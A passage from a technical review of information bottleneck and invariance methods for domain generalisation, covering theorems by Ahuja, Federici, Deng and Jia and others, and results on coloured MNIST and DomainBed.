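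The paper distinguishes these examples by whether their invariant features are fully or partially informative. Invariant features are fully informative if, in every domain, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known, and partially informative if it adds something in at least one domain. Random label errors alone don't make the invariant features partially informative, but they do in the XOR example because X₃ copies the label after the errors and so carries information about them. Ahuja and colleagues expect invariant features to be fully informative in most datasets with human labels, since people label the animal and ignore the grass. The exception is blurred photographs, where an annotator may rely on the grass.

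### Why a sufficient representation can't fix concept shift

The nuisance bound assumes a sufficient Z. For partially informative data, sufficiency is itself the problem, as Federici and colleagues show with a lower limit on error. They measure error as the KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the model's, averaged over inputs. Let D mark training or test data, and let α be the smaller of the two shares. For any model,

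training error + test error ≥ I(Y;D|X) / (1 − α)

In the XOR example with equal shares, I(Y;D|X) is 0.286 nats, so the training and test errors add up to at least 0.57 nats. A sufficient Z with the best classifier on top matches the training distribution exactly, so its training error is zero and its test error must be at least 0.57 nats. Its actual test error is 1.42 nats. To do better in the test domain, an encoder has to discard some information that predicts the label in training.

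Discarding information is necessary but, as Federici and colleagues warn, not sufficient. In the XOR example, a representation that keeps both the XOR and X₃ has a concept shift of 0.286 nats. Dropping X₃ reduces the shift to 0, but dropping the XOR raises it to 0.368. The bottleneck drops the XOR when β is between 0.08 and 0.53.

Their upper bound on test error has two parts: the label information that the encoder lost, measured in the test domain, and the mismatch between the classifier and the true label probabilities given Z. A useful penalty would lower the mismatch at the smallest cost in lost information. For that one needs to observe something about how the training data came to be selected. If an observed factor E, such as the hospital, together with independent noise decides which examples end up in the training set, then

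I(Y;D|Z) ≤ I(Y;E|Z)

and the right side is the kind of term that the invariant information bottleneck penalises. The catch is that one can compute it only on training data. The argument needs a value of zero there to imply a value of zero overall, which can fail when the training domains are too similar. It also gives no guarantee for values of Z that never occur in training, where the classifier has had nothing to learn from.

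### Guarantees for linear classifiers

Values that never occur in training are also the main obstacle in Ahuja and colleagues' general theory, which extends the two-bit example to vectors U of invariant features and V of spurious features. The input X is an invertible linear mixture of U and V. The label depends on which side of a hyperplane U falls, and is flipped at random with probability q, which is below one half. The distributions of U and V may change in any way between domains, while the hyperplane and q stay fixed. A method succeeds if its error is q, the lowest possible, in every domain that fits this description, a worst-case standard much stricter than low average error.

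Without further assumptions, no algorithm meets this requirement. Theorem 2 states that if the training values of U are bounded and the hyperplane separates them with a margin, every deterministic algorithm has an error above q in some permitted domain. For example, suppose U has two dimensions and all training examples lie close to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Boundaries perpendicular to (1, 0) and to (0.8, 0.6) both separate the examples, but they classify the point (0.1, −1) differently, and a new domain may consist entirely of such points.

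Linear regression doesn't have this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM succeeds there however far U and V move, provided the number of sufficiently different training domains is more than twice the number of input dimensions. Numerical targets determine the slope of a line, which holds everywhere, while a class label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on.

Classification can avoid this problem if there is support overlap. A feature's support is the set of values it takes with positive probability. U has support overlap if every value it takes in a new domain also occurred in at least one training domain, even if at a very different frequency. In the cows and camels example, this means that the new domain has no animals of an unfamiliar shape.

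Theorem 3 keeps the conditions on U and adds support overlap for it. If every combination of U and V in the new domain also occurred in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even with classifiers that use the spurious features. If V takes new values, both fail. The bottleneck is therefore unnecessary when the new domain contains only combinations seen in training. In the two-bit example, a test domain where the background correlation reverses from 90% to 10% meets this condition, so a classifier with no training errors makes no errors there either. With exact solutions and unlimited data, a reversed correlation does not harm ERM, but an unfamiliar background can.

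The bottleneck deals with unfamiliar backgrounds in Theorem 4, for fully informative features. The theorem requires the overlap for U but not for V. It also requires that in every training domain V is a linear function of U plus noise,

V = AU + W

where W is bounded noise with mean zero. Take a classifier that puts weights a on U and b on V. Its output is

a·U + b·V = (a + Aᵀb)·U + b·W

If the classifier is as accurate as possible, this output has the correct sign for every value of the noise. The noise averages to zero, so (a + Aᵀb)·U on its own has the correct sign too. Deleting b·W therefore changes no training predictions, and it lowers the entropy of the output because the noise is independent. A classifier with the lowest entropy thus has b = 0 and ignores V. This is why IB-ERM and IB-IRM succeed, while the ERM and IRM objectives do not favor b = 0.

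The other half of Theorem 4 concerns linear regression in which V correlates with the noise in the label. The invariant features are then partially informative, and IRM and IB-IRM succeed where ERM and IB-ERM fail. A further result extends the joint benefit to classification. In the table, "covered" means the training domains include every value the feature takes in a new domain.

| Task | Invariant features | U covered | V covered | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
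|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Either kind | No | Either | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | Yes, jointly with U | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | No | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Classification | Partially informative | Yes | No | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Regression | Partially informative | No | No | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |

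Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when the kind of data is unknown, because it is the only method that works in every row where any method does. This advice is reasonable within the model, but the classification guarantee depends heavily on the equation V = AU + W, which makes the spurious features a noisier version of the invariant ones.

### When the invariant features are the noisier ones

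Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reverse that equation. If U = AV + W, the invariant features contain the extra noise, so minimising entropy removes those features.

Their example has one feature of each kind, and the label is the sign of U. V is always −2 in one training domain and always 2 in the other, and U equals V plus or minus 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of V gets every training label right. IB-IRM penalises entropy within domains, but V is constant within each domain and so has zero entropy, which makes this classifier an optimal solution. In the test domain, V is always 1 and U is either −1 or 3. Both values of U occurred in training, so support overlap holds, but the classifier is wrong half the time.

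Deng and Jia's other counterexample avoids a possible objection to this one, that it is contrived because each training domain contains only one class. U takes the values ±2, ±3 and ±4 equally often in every domain, which gives a penalty of 1.792 nats. V is 1 or −1 depending on the label in one training domain and 0.5 or −0.5 in the other, which gives a penalty of 0.693 nats. V again predicts every training label, but its sign reverses in the test domain, so the classifier that IB-IRM selects is wrong on every test example. A nonlinear encoder could reduce U to its sign, which would have the same penalty as V. But the signs of U and V agree on every training example, so the training data would not favor either one.

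ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail, even with support overlap for U, if a hyperplane in the space of spurious features separates the classes across all training domains and the spurious features have lower entropy than the invariant ones in each domain.

With few domains and many features, spurious features can usually separate the classes perfectly. If each domain has one typical background per class, three domains supply six points for two classes, and in a space of seven or more dimensions a hyperplane can almost always separate six points however they are labeled. Deng and Jia place the risk where the number of training domains is less than half the number of spurious dimensions. Image datasets with a handful of domains are well below that threshold. It is harder to say whether the spurious features also have lower entropy. A single flat background color surely has lower entropy than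 the shape of an animal, but a photographed meadow, with every blade of grass, may well not.

Deng and Jia's remedy is an algorithm that uses extra labels from a person. It trains IB-ERM, pushes the features it found to extreme values in both directions while holding the rest of the input fixed, and has the person label the two altered examples. If the labels agree, the features were spurious, and the algorithm deletes them and starts again on what remains. Deng and Jia prove that this recovers the invariant features even from a single domain. Their proof also replaces support overlap with a weaker condition, that every linear classifier that is optimal for the training values of U is also optimal for the test values. The result depends on having someone who can label the altered examples, and it isn't obvious how to make such examples for photographs.

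### Training speed

The results on linear classifiers compare exact solutions, which training rarely reaches. In the two-bit example, gradient descent moves towards the classifier that ignores the background, with or without a bottleneck, but at very different speeds.

Theorem 5 of Ahuja and colleagues compares IB-ERM with ERM on that example. It assumes an exponential loss, a variance penalty of strength γ and gradient descent in continuous time, and it tracks the ratio |w₂/w₁| of the background weight to the shape weight. With the penalty, the ratio falls to ε within a time of

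t = W₀(1/(2γ)) / (2(1 − p)ε)

where W₀(x) is the number w that solves w·eʷ = x. At that same time the ratio under ERM is still at least

ln[(1 + 2p)/(3 − 2p)] / ln(1 + t)

For p = 0.9, γ = 0.58 and ε = 0.001, t is about 2,575. By then, IB-ERM's ratio is 0.001, while the formula gives at least 0.108 for ERM (the paper quotes 0.09). IB-ERM reaches a ratio of 0.01 before t = 260, but ERM needs t to exceed 10³⁶ because its ratio shrinks only with the logarithm of time.

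Coding the features as ±1 shows why. Under ERM, the background weight soon reaches about ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.1 and stays there. The ratio declines only because the shape weight keeps growing, and that growth slows as the loss approaches zero. The variance penalty stops the growth, and the weights settle at W₀(1/(2γ)) = 0.515 for shape and exactly zero for the background.

In practice, this result may matter more than the guarantee about unfamiliar backgrounds, since it explains how a network could stay dependent on the background through any practical amount of training. But the theorem covers only two weights and data in which shape determines the label. In the XOR example, reaching the optimum faster would mean coming to rely on X₃ sooner.

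### Label proportions and nonlinear encoders

Neural networks aren't linear, and for them the available results are more general and say less about any particular feature. Dong, Gong and colleagues, in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2025), treat domains as random draws from a population of possible domains, so that D now ranges over unseen domains as well as the training ones. They split the shift that a classifier faces into

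I(Z,Y;D) = I(Y;D) + I(Z;D|Y)

Here I(Y;D) measures how much the label proportions differ between domains. I(Z;D|Y) measures how much the features within a class differ. The bottleneck limits the part within classes, by the same steps as in the nuisance bound with D in place of N:

I(Z;D|Y) = I(Z;D,Y) − I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

The right side is again the superfluous information, but this time Z need not be sufficient, and the spurious features may correlate arbitrarily strongly with the label. If the encoder removes all superfluous information across the population of domains, the features of each class have the same distribution in every domain.

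The encoder cannot change the remaining term, I(Y;D). If two domains are equally large and cows make up half of the photographs in one and 90% in the other, I(Y;D) is 0.10 nats whatever Z is. Dong and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion that the bottleneck promotes generalisation to cases where I(Y;D) is close to zero.

How small the shift has to be follows from another of their bounds. For a fixed classifier and a loss between 0 and 1, the probability that the loss in a new domain differs from the average over domains by ε or more is at most

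I(Z,Y;D) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.1, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the shift is under 0.02 nats. Bounding the probability at 10% requires a shift of at most 0.002 nats. The difference in label proportions just described is 50 times that, and the rates that Alemi and colleagues measured on handwritten digits exceeded what the labels required by several nats. So the bound supports the direction of the penalty, but it doesn't certify any model that people have trained.

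A more basic difficulty is that I(X;Z|Y) in this inequality is an average over all domains, and training data cover only some. Suppose the background always agrees with the shape in training and never does in the test domain. A representation of the background alone then has no superfluous information in training. Over an equal mixture of the two domains it has 0.693 nats, all of it information about the domain. Dong and colleagues address this by bounding the distance between the training and population versions of the relevant distributions. The bound is small if the trained weights depend little on any single source domain, so they also recommend matching gradients across domains. However, the bound also contains the largest ratio between the two densities. In the background example, the test domain contains pairs of background and label that have zero probability in training, so that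 ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Compressing only the Markov blanket

If compression can't separate stable features from unstable ones, one option is to select features before compressing. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) does this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The encoder receives only the label's Markov blanket, which consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, other variables provide no further information about the label.

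For jointly Gaussian variables, the bottleneck has an exact solution, which projects the input onto the directions most strongly correlated with the label. Javidian proves that restricting the input to the label's Markov blanket loses nothing at any level of compression, because the best directions computed from all variables already lie within the blanket. In the paper's opening demonstration, however, the unrestricted version collapses after variables outside the blanket reverse sign. The theorem implies that the two versions would be the same predictor with unlimited data, so the collapse must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as estimation from a finite sample. The demonstration therefore supports using fewer variables more than it supports a claim about compression.

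The transfer guarantee assumes that the label's distribution given its blanket is the same in both domains, so the best predictor from the blanket is also the same. A predictor's excess error is its error above that of the best predictor. For squared error, Javidian shows that the excess error in the new domain is at most ρ times the excess error in the old one, where ρ is the largest ratio of the new density to the old density over values of the blanket variables. If the new domain contains values that the old one lacked, ρ is infinite, so a finite ρ requires support overlap. If the label's distribution given the blanket does change, the old domain's best predictor has an excess error in the new domain equal to the mean squared change in the label's expected value given the blanket.

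The inequality holds for any predictor that uses only the blanket, whether or not a bottleneck compresses it. In the Gaussian case, restricting the predictor to the blanket also reduces the number of examples needed, because the excess error is proportional to the number of blanket variables divided by the number of examples. No corresponding theorem exists for the neural-network version.

How much the blanket helps depends on where the spurious feature sits in the graph. In the two-bit example, the background is an effect of the shape and not of the label, so the label's blanket contains only the shape and the encoder never receives the background. In the XOR example, X₃ is a direct effect of the label, so it belongs to the blanket and the encoder receives it. Because c varies between domains, the label's distribution given the blanket also varies. The assumption therefore fails in the same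 case where compression alone selects the wrong feature.

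## Experiments with planted spurious features

Nobody can list every shortcut in a set of photographs, so it is hard to check whether a penalty has removed the right information. Several groups have therefore built datasets with a planted shortcut, such as a colour or a painted line, so that they know what the model should discard. They can also train an oracle, which is the same model trained on data where the shortcut is unrelated to the label, to see how well a classifier can do without it. However, the results depend heavily on how strong and how simple the designers make the shortcut. These experiments can show whether a method is able to remove a particular kind of shortcut, but not how often real data contain that kind.

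### Linear unit tests

The simplest datasets of this kind are the linear unit tests, synthetic problems that Aubin and colleagues designed in 2021. Each problem also has a version in which a random rotation mixes the features, so no single input is purely invariant or purely spurious. Ahuja and colleagues ran ERM, IRM and their two bottleneck methods on all of them.

Example 1 is a regression problem in which the invariant features cause the label and the label causes the spurious features. The noise variance differs between domains (0.1, 1.5 and 2.0 in the first three). The spurious features reflect the noise in the label, so the invariant features are only partially informative.

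Example 2 is a version of the cows and camels problem. The shape features lie near +0.01 for cows and −0.01 for camels, and the background features lie near +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Shape determines the label completely. In the first three domains, background agrees with shape 95%, 97% and 99% of the time.

In Example 3 the label is a fair coin flip, and the invariant and spurious features each scatter around a centre that depends on the label. The invariant centres are the same in every domain, while each domain has its own randomly drawn spurious centres. Here too the invariant features are partially informative.

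The table gives the squared error for Example 1 and the share of wrong answers for the others.

| Test | Invariant features | Domains | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Partially informative | 3 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Example 1 | Partially informative | 6 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 22.2 |
| Example 2 | Fully informative | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
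| Example 2 | Fully informative | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | Partially informative | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 | Partially informative | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The results mostly match the theorems. Where shape determines the label, the bottleneck removes nearly all of the error, while IRM removes none. Where the spurious features carry extra information about the label, IRM helps more than the bottleneck. In Example 1 with three domains, IRM closes about three quarters of the gap between ERM and the oracle. IB-ERM closes about a seventh, which is well within the variation between runs. With six domains, the errors in Example 1 vary so much between runs that the averages are of little use.

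In Example 3 with three domains, every method performs close to chance. When three centres are drawn at random in a space of at least three dimensions, there is nearly always a single linear rule on the spurious features that works in all three domains, so comparing the domains doesn't reveal the shortcut. With six domains, such a rule is harder to find, and the errors fall.

IB-IRM's results on Example 2 depart most clearly from the theorems. It should succeed there, and does with three domains, but with six its error is 0.43, compared with 0.02 for IB-ERM. Deng and Jia repeated the test and found a similar pattern, with errors of 0.00 for three domains and 0.30 for six. The theorem treats both penalties as exact constraints, but in training they are terms added to the loss, whose weights must be chosen, and Ahuja and colleagues tried only 20 random settings. This weakens their advice to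 use IB-IRM whenever the kind of data is unknown.

If the backgrounds in Example 2 were shuffled within each of the three domains, a classifier that used only the background would be wrong 45% of the time, which is almost exactly the error rate of ERM and IRM. That classifier also misclassifies about 3% of the training examples, while one that uses shape misclassifies none. The training data therefore contain enough information to favor shape over background. ERM fails to learn this because the shape features are a hundred times smaller than the background features, so gradient descent is slow to use them.

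Deng and Jia provide good evidence for this explanation. With a single linear layer, ERM had an error of 0.45 and IB-ERM had an error of 0.00. When they added another linear layer in front, ERM's error also fell to 0.00. Two linear layers can represent exactly the same classifiers as one, so the extra layer changed only how the model trained. Example 2 is therefore better evidence that the bottleneck speeds up training than that it is needed to identify the right classifier.

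Deng and Jia also tried a harder version, in which the background always agrees with shape during training. With three domains, ERM's error was again 0.45, and IB-ERM's was 0.22. Apart from their scale, shape and background are interchangeable in these training data, so no information penalty could favor one over the other. A classifier that weighted them equally would have to guess whenever they conflicted, which would give an overall error of about 0.22. IB-ERM's error therefore suggests that it learned to average the two rather than drop the background.

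### Coloured digits

Coloured MNIST applies the same idea to images of handwritten digits. It has two variants, and the difference between them matters a great deal for the bottleneck.

CS-CMNIST (CS stands for covariate shift) has ten classes, one for each digit, and assigns each digit a colour. In one training domain, every image has its digit's assigned colour. In the other, 90% of images do and the rest get a random colour. All test colours are random. The digit's shape determines the label, so the invariant features are fully informative.

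AC-CMNIST (AC for anti-causal) is the original dataset of Arjovsky and colleagues. It has two classes, digits below 5 and digits from 5 up, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. Each digit is then coloured red or green according to its flipped label, with an error rate of 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Colour therefore predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average in training, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Shape predicts it correctly at most 75% of the time in both. This is essentially the XOR example with images, so the invariant features are only partially informative.

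Ahuja and colleagues report the following test accuracies, in percent.

| Dataset | Data used to choose penalty strength | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST | Training domains | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 99.0 |
| AC-CMNIST | Test domain | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 70.4 |
| AC-CMNIST | Training domains | 17.2 | 17.7 | 16.5 | 18.4 | – |

On CS-CMNIST the bottleneck adds 11.5 points and IRM adds about one, as expected when shape determines the label. But the oracle reaches 99.0%, so the bottleneck closes only about 30% of the gap. The gain doesn't depend on tuning with test-domain images, since choosing the penalty strength on them gave nearly the same results. Ahuja and colleagues found the penalty much more effective on the 256 features of the last hidden layer than on the output, where their theory puts it.

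CS-CMNIST doesn't test the claim about unfamiliar backgrounds, however, because every pairing of digit and colour in the test domain also occurs in training. About 2,000 of the 40,000 training images get a random colour, which gives roughly 20 images per pairing. By the theorems, ERM also succeeds in this situation, given unlimited data and exact optimisation. As in Example 2, the bottleneck helps with something that ERM could have learned but didn't.

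A better test of unfamiliar backgrounds is a dataset that places objects from the COCO photo collection on coloured backgrounds. In training, each of the ten classes appears on its own background colour 80% of the time, and the test uses entirely new colours. Without any tuning, ERM scored 22.7%, IB-ERM 31.7% and IB-IRM 25.1%. IRM averaged 18.5%, with a standard deviation of ten points. IB-ERM did best, as the theory predicts, although its accuracy was still poor.

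On AC-CMNIST, IB-ERM scores 50.2%, about chance level for two classes, while ERM scores 16.8%. A strong enough penalty removes both colour and shape, and the resulting guesses are more accurate than a classifier that relies on colour after its correlation with the label has reversed. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty strength for this dataset using test-domain images, so their procedure favoured a penalty that reduces the classifier to guessing.

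IRM's 67.0% is a success, close to the oracle, but it depends on the same tuning. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on images from the training domains instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. This is hard to avoid, because on those images a model that uses colour can reach 85% and one that ignores it at most 75%, so someone without labelled test data would discard the model that transfers. In the other variant, where shape determines the label, training accuracy and test accuracy don't conflict in this way.

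### The invariant information bottleneck on digits and lines

Li and colleagues tested their invariant information bottleneck (IIB), which penalises both I(X;Z) and I(Y;D|Z), on CS-CMNIST and on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To make the shortcut in CIFAR-10, they drew a vertical line through each of the three colour channels and a horizontal line through the first. Each of the four lines has two possible brightness values, which gives 16 patterns, and they assigned a different one to each class. About half the training images get their own class's pattern, and the rest get another class's pattern. The test images have no lines.

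| Method | CS-CMNIST, test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 with lines, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 11.2 ± 0.3 | 65.6 ± 0.3 |
| IRM | 58.0 ± 0.9 | 42.7 ± 0.3 |
| IB-ERM | 58.5 ± 0.9 | 69.7 ± 0.4 |
| IB-IRM | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 65.8 ± 0.8 |
| IIB without the I(Y;D∣Z) penalty | 69.5 ± 0.8 | 69.5 ± 0.8 |
| IIB without the I(X;Z) penalty | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 66.9 ± 0.3 |
| IIB | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |

IIB has the highest average on both datasets, but its advantage over ERM on CS-CMNIST depends heavily on whose ERM baseline is used. Li and colleagues report 11.2% test accuracy for ERM, while Ahuja and colleagues report 60.3% on what should be the same dataset. IIB's advantage is 63 points over the first baseline and 14 over the second. A classifier that used only colour would get about 95.5% on held-out training images and 10% in the test. Li and colleagues' ERM network got 95.4% and 11.2%, so it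 seems to have learned almost nothing about shape, while the other group's network had learned a good deal. Differences in architecture or training length could explain this.

The other problem is in the two rows where Li and colleagues remove one penalty at a time. The test accuracies and standard deviations are identical for the two datasets, to the second decimal place, although the validation accuracies differ by more than ten points. Such a match is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the test results for at least one dataset were probably copied by mistake. These rows are the only direct evidence of how much each penalty contributes to IIB, and they are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

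The comparison between IIB and its closest rival, IB-IRM, is also weaker than it looks. On CS-CMNIST, IIB beats IB-IRM by 2.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The IB-IRM figure and its standard deviation exactly match those in Ahuja and colleagues' paper, which suggests that Li and colleagues took them from there instead of running the method on their own network. Li and colleagues' figure for IB-ERM is 13 points lower than the one in that paper.

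The results on CIFAR-10 are more convincing. IB-ERM improves on ERM by 4.1 points and IIB improves on it by 5.4, with small variation between runs. The test images also differ from nearly everything in training because they have no lines. IRM does much worse than ERM, but its validation accuracy is also low (63.8%, against 90.1% for ERM), so the IRM penalty seems to have interfered with learning to classify the photographs in general.

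### When the shortcut is the simpler feature

The colour in AC-CMNIST takes two values, so its entropy is at most 0.69 nats, whereas identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 2.30 nats. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a bottleneck on its own may keep the colour and drop the digit. As in the XOR example, reducing the digit to one bit would not help, because the colour would still predict the label better in training.

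Their experiments support this. In their set-up, a small device encodes an image, a simulated radio channel adds noise to the code, and a server classifies the image from the noisy code. On coloured MNIST, with the same label noise and rates of colour agreement as AC-CMNIST, ordinary training reached 11% to 20% accuracy, depending on the amount of channel noise. Adding the VIB penalty gave 13% to 18%. IRM reached 55% to 67%, and both penalties together 57% to 68%, again with tuning on the test domain.

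VIB stayed far below the 50% that Ahuja and colleagues' IB-ERM reached on similar data, probably because its penalty was milder. Li, Shao and colleagues tried values of β up to 0.01, while Ahuja and colleagues searched weights from 0.1 to 18,000 for their variance penalty. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the outcomes fit the XOR calculation, in which the representation keeps the spurious bit under a mild penalty and nothing under a strong one.

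On a second dataset, with coloured objects and only 10% label noise, VIB did improve on ordinary training, by one to eight points. IRM again helped more.

Deng and Jia built two synthetic tests to make the spurious features simpler than the invariant ones. In one, the spurious features form two tight clusters, and the invariant features are the same values with a lot of noise added. In the other, the invariant features range over tens of units and the spurious ones over only a few. The table below gives the error rates with three training domains and ten settings tried per method. The last column is their own algorithm, CSIB, which requires a person to label altered examples.

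| Test | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant features are noisy copies of spurious ones | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Invariant features have a much wider spread | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Here, ERM classifies most test examples correctly without the bottleneck penalty but does no better than chance with it. IRM does well even though the theorem includes it among the methods that fail. The theorem shows only that IRM's objective permits a bad solution, and training happened to find a good one here, which it doesn't always do. In the rotated version of the first test, ERM's error was 0.50 and IRM's was 0.14.

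Deng and Jia also ran coloured MNIST with the same flipping rates as AC-CMNIST. ERM and IB-ERM both scored 9.9%, as a classifier that used only colour would. IRM scored 20.4% and IB-IRM 43.8%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Ahuja and colleagues reported 67.0% for IRM and 67.7% for IB-IRM. The two groups built the same shortcut, yet their IRM scores differ by 46.6 points, more than most of the differences between methods in either paper. Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers, but they still depend on how much tuning each method received.

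### Separating the objective from the bound

If VIB keeps the colour, the cause could be either the bottleneck objective or the variational bound that replaces it. To distinguish between them, Federici and colleagues used coloured MNIST, where the pair of colour and digit contains everything about the image that matters for the label. Because there are only 20 such pairs, they could calculate each mutual information exactly, optimise the exact objective directly, and compare the result with a neural network trained on the images.

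They did this for the original dataset and two variants. In d-CMNIST, some digits are more common in some domains, and y-CMNIST does the same with labels. Besides the bottleneck, they optimised penalties on I(Z;D), I(Y;D|Z) and I(Z;D|Y). They measured test cross-entropy instead of accuracy, to detect overconfident predictions as well as wrong ones.

No penalty was best on every dataset. On the original data, penalising either I(Y;D|Z) or I(Z;D|Y) reduced the test loss while keeping useful information about the digit. On d-CMNIST, only penalising I(Y;D|Z) worked, because some digits are more common in some domains and a penalty on I(Z;D|Y) therefore also penalises information about the digit. On y-CMNIST, only penalising I(Z;D|Y) worked, because the label frequencies differ between domains and no representation, not even an empty one, can bring I(Y;D|Z) to zero.

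The networks often fell short of the exact solutions. IRM, which is meant to lower I(Y;D|Z), ended far from the optimum on both variants. The adversarial method for I(Z;D|Y) was unstable on y-CMNIST, the only dataset where its objective was clearly the right one. On d-CMNIST, penalising I(Z;D) or I(Z;D|Y) did no better than VIB, which uses no domain labels.

As the penalty grew, VIB followed a different path from the exact bottleneck. The exact calculation covers only colour and digit, but a network can also discard handwriting style, and the objective doesn't specify which of the three to discard first. Federici and colleagues attribute the order to the network's architecture. Two networks with the same penalty and rate could therefore differ in whether they still encode colour.

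## Results on real datasets

Ordinary photographs have no planted shortcut to check, so the usual test is accuracy on a domain not seen in training. A penalty can raise that accuracy by a few points, but so can a larger network, more tuning or a different rule for choosing which trained model to report. A gain is therefore weak evidence that the penalty helps unless the baseline is strong.

### DomainBed

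By 2020, researchers had published results for more than thirty domain generalisation methods, using different datasets, networks and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight other methods under identical conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy, in percent, of ERM and of the best other method on each dataset.

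| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | ERM | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 3 strengths of colour correlation | 2 | 70,000 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 10 | 70,000 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 5 | 10,729 | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images, real photos | 65 | 15,588 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
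| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife camera sites | 10 | 24,788 | 47.2 | 49.3 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from photos to quick drawings | 345 | 586,575 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

Each domain is used in turn as the test domain. For PACS, this means training on art, cartoons and photos and testing on sketches, then doing the same for the other three domains and averaging the four accuracies. For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate and penalty strength. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

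The simplest rule for choosing among the 20 models, and the one used for the table, is to take the model with the highest accuracy on unused images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation instead holds out each training domain in turn and takes the settings that work best on the held-out domains. An oracle rule uses images from the test domain to choose the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report oracle results but don't consider them a valid benchmark.

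Under the simple rule, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, had the highest average, 67.2%. Domain-adversarial training averaged 66.4% and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. The choice of rule mattered more, since ERM averaged 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.9% with the oracle. Coloured MNIST accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM lost under leave-one-domain-out validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

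Their ERM also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2 points on the four datasets where they made that comparison. They suspect this was due to a larger network (ResNet-50, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection), careful tuning and strong data augmentation (random crops, flips, colour changes and conversions to greyscale). They describe augmentation as a way to remove features. An ERM model trained on randomly recoloured images therefore already has a kind of bottleneck, and an information penalty has to improve on what a person chose to discard.

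Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open whether another method could beat ERM. They also doubt that some of these datasets are realistic, because someone who needed to classify cartoons would label a few. None of the nine methods used an information bottleneck, so the study provides a baseline for judging the penalties but doesn't test them.

### IIB, IB-ERM and MetaVIB

Li and colleagues tested their invariant information bottleneck (IIB) on DomainBed against 13 baselines, with leave-one-domain-out validation. The best baseline was MLDG, which simulates domain shift during training.

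| Dataset | ERM | MLDG | IIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 36.7 ± 0.2 | 39.9 ± 1.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 97.7 ± 0.0 | 97.6 ± 0.0 | 97.2 ± 0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.2 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 1.6 |
| PACS | 83.0 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 1.7 | 83.9 ± 0.2 |
| Office-Home | 65.7 ± 0.5 | 66.1 ± 0.5 | 68.6 ± 0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 41.4 ± 1.4 | 46.2 ± 0.9 | 45.8 ± 1.4 |
| DomainNet | 40.6 ± 0.2 | 41.0 ± 0.2 | 41.5 ± 2.3 |
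| Average | 63.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

Li and colleagues give IIB's margin as 0.9 points in the abstract and 0.7 in the introduction. The table matches the 0.9 figure, but half of that margin comes from coloured MNIST. On the five datasets without handwritten digits, IIB averages 63.4%. The best baseline on those five is Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains and averages 63.0%.

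The gain over ERM looks better, at 1.7 points on average. On natural images it comes mainly from Terra Incognita (4.4 points) and Office-Home (2.9). But in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ERM scored 46.2% on Terra Incognita under the same selection rule, slightly more than IIB, so the two ERM results differ by more than the 4.4 points IIB gained. The Office-Home gain is more reliable, since IIB also beats the earlier ERM figure there, by 1.3 points.

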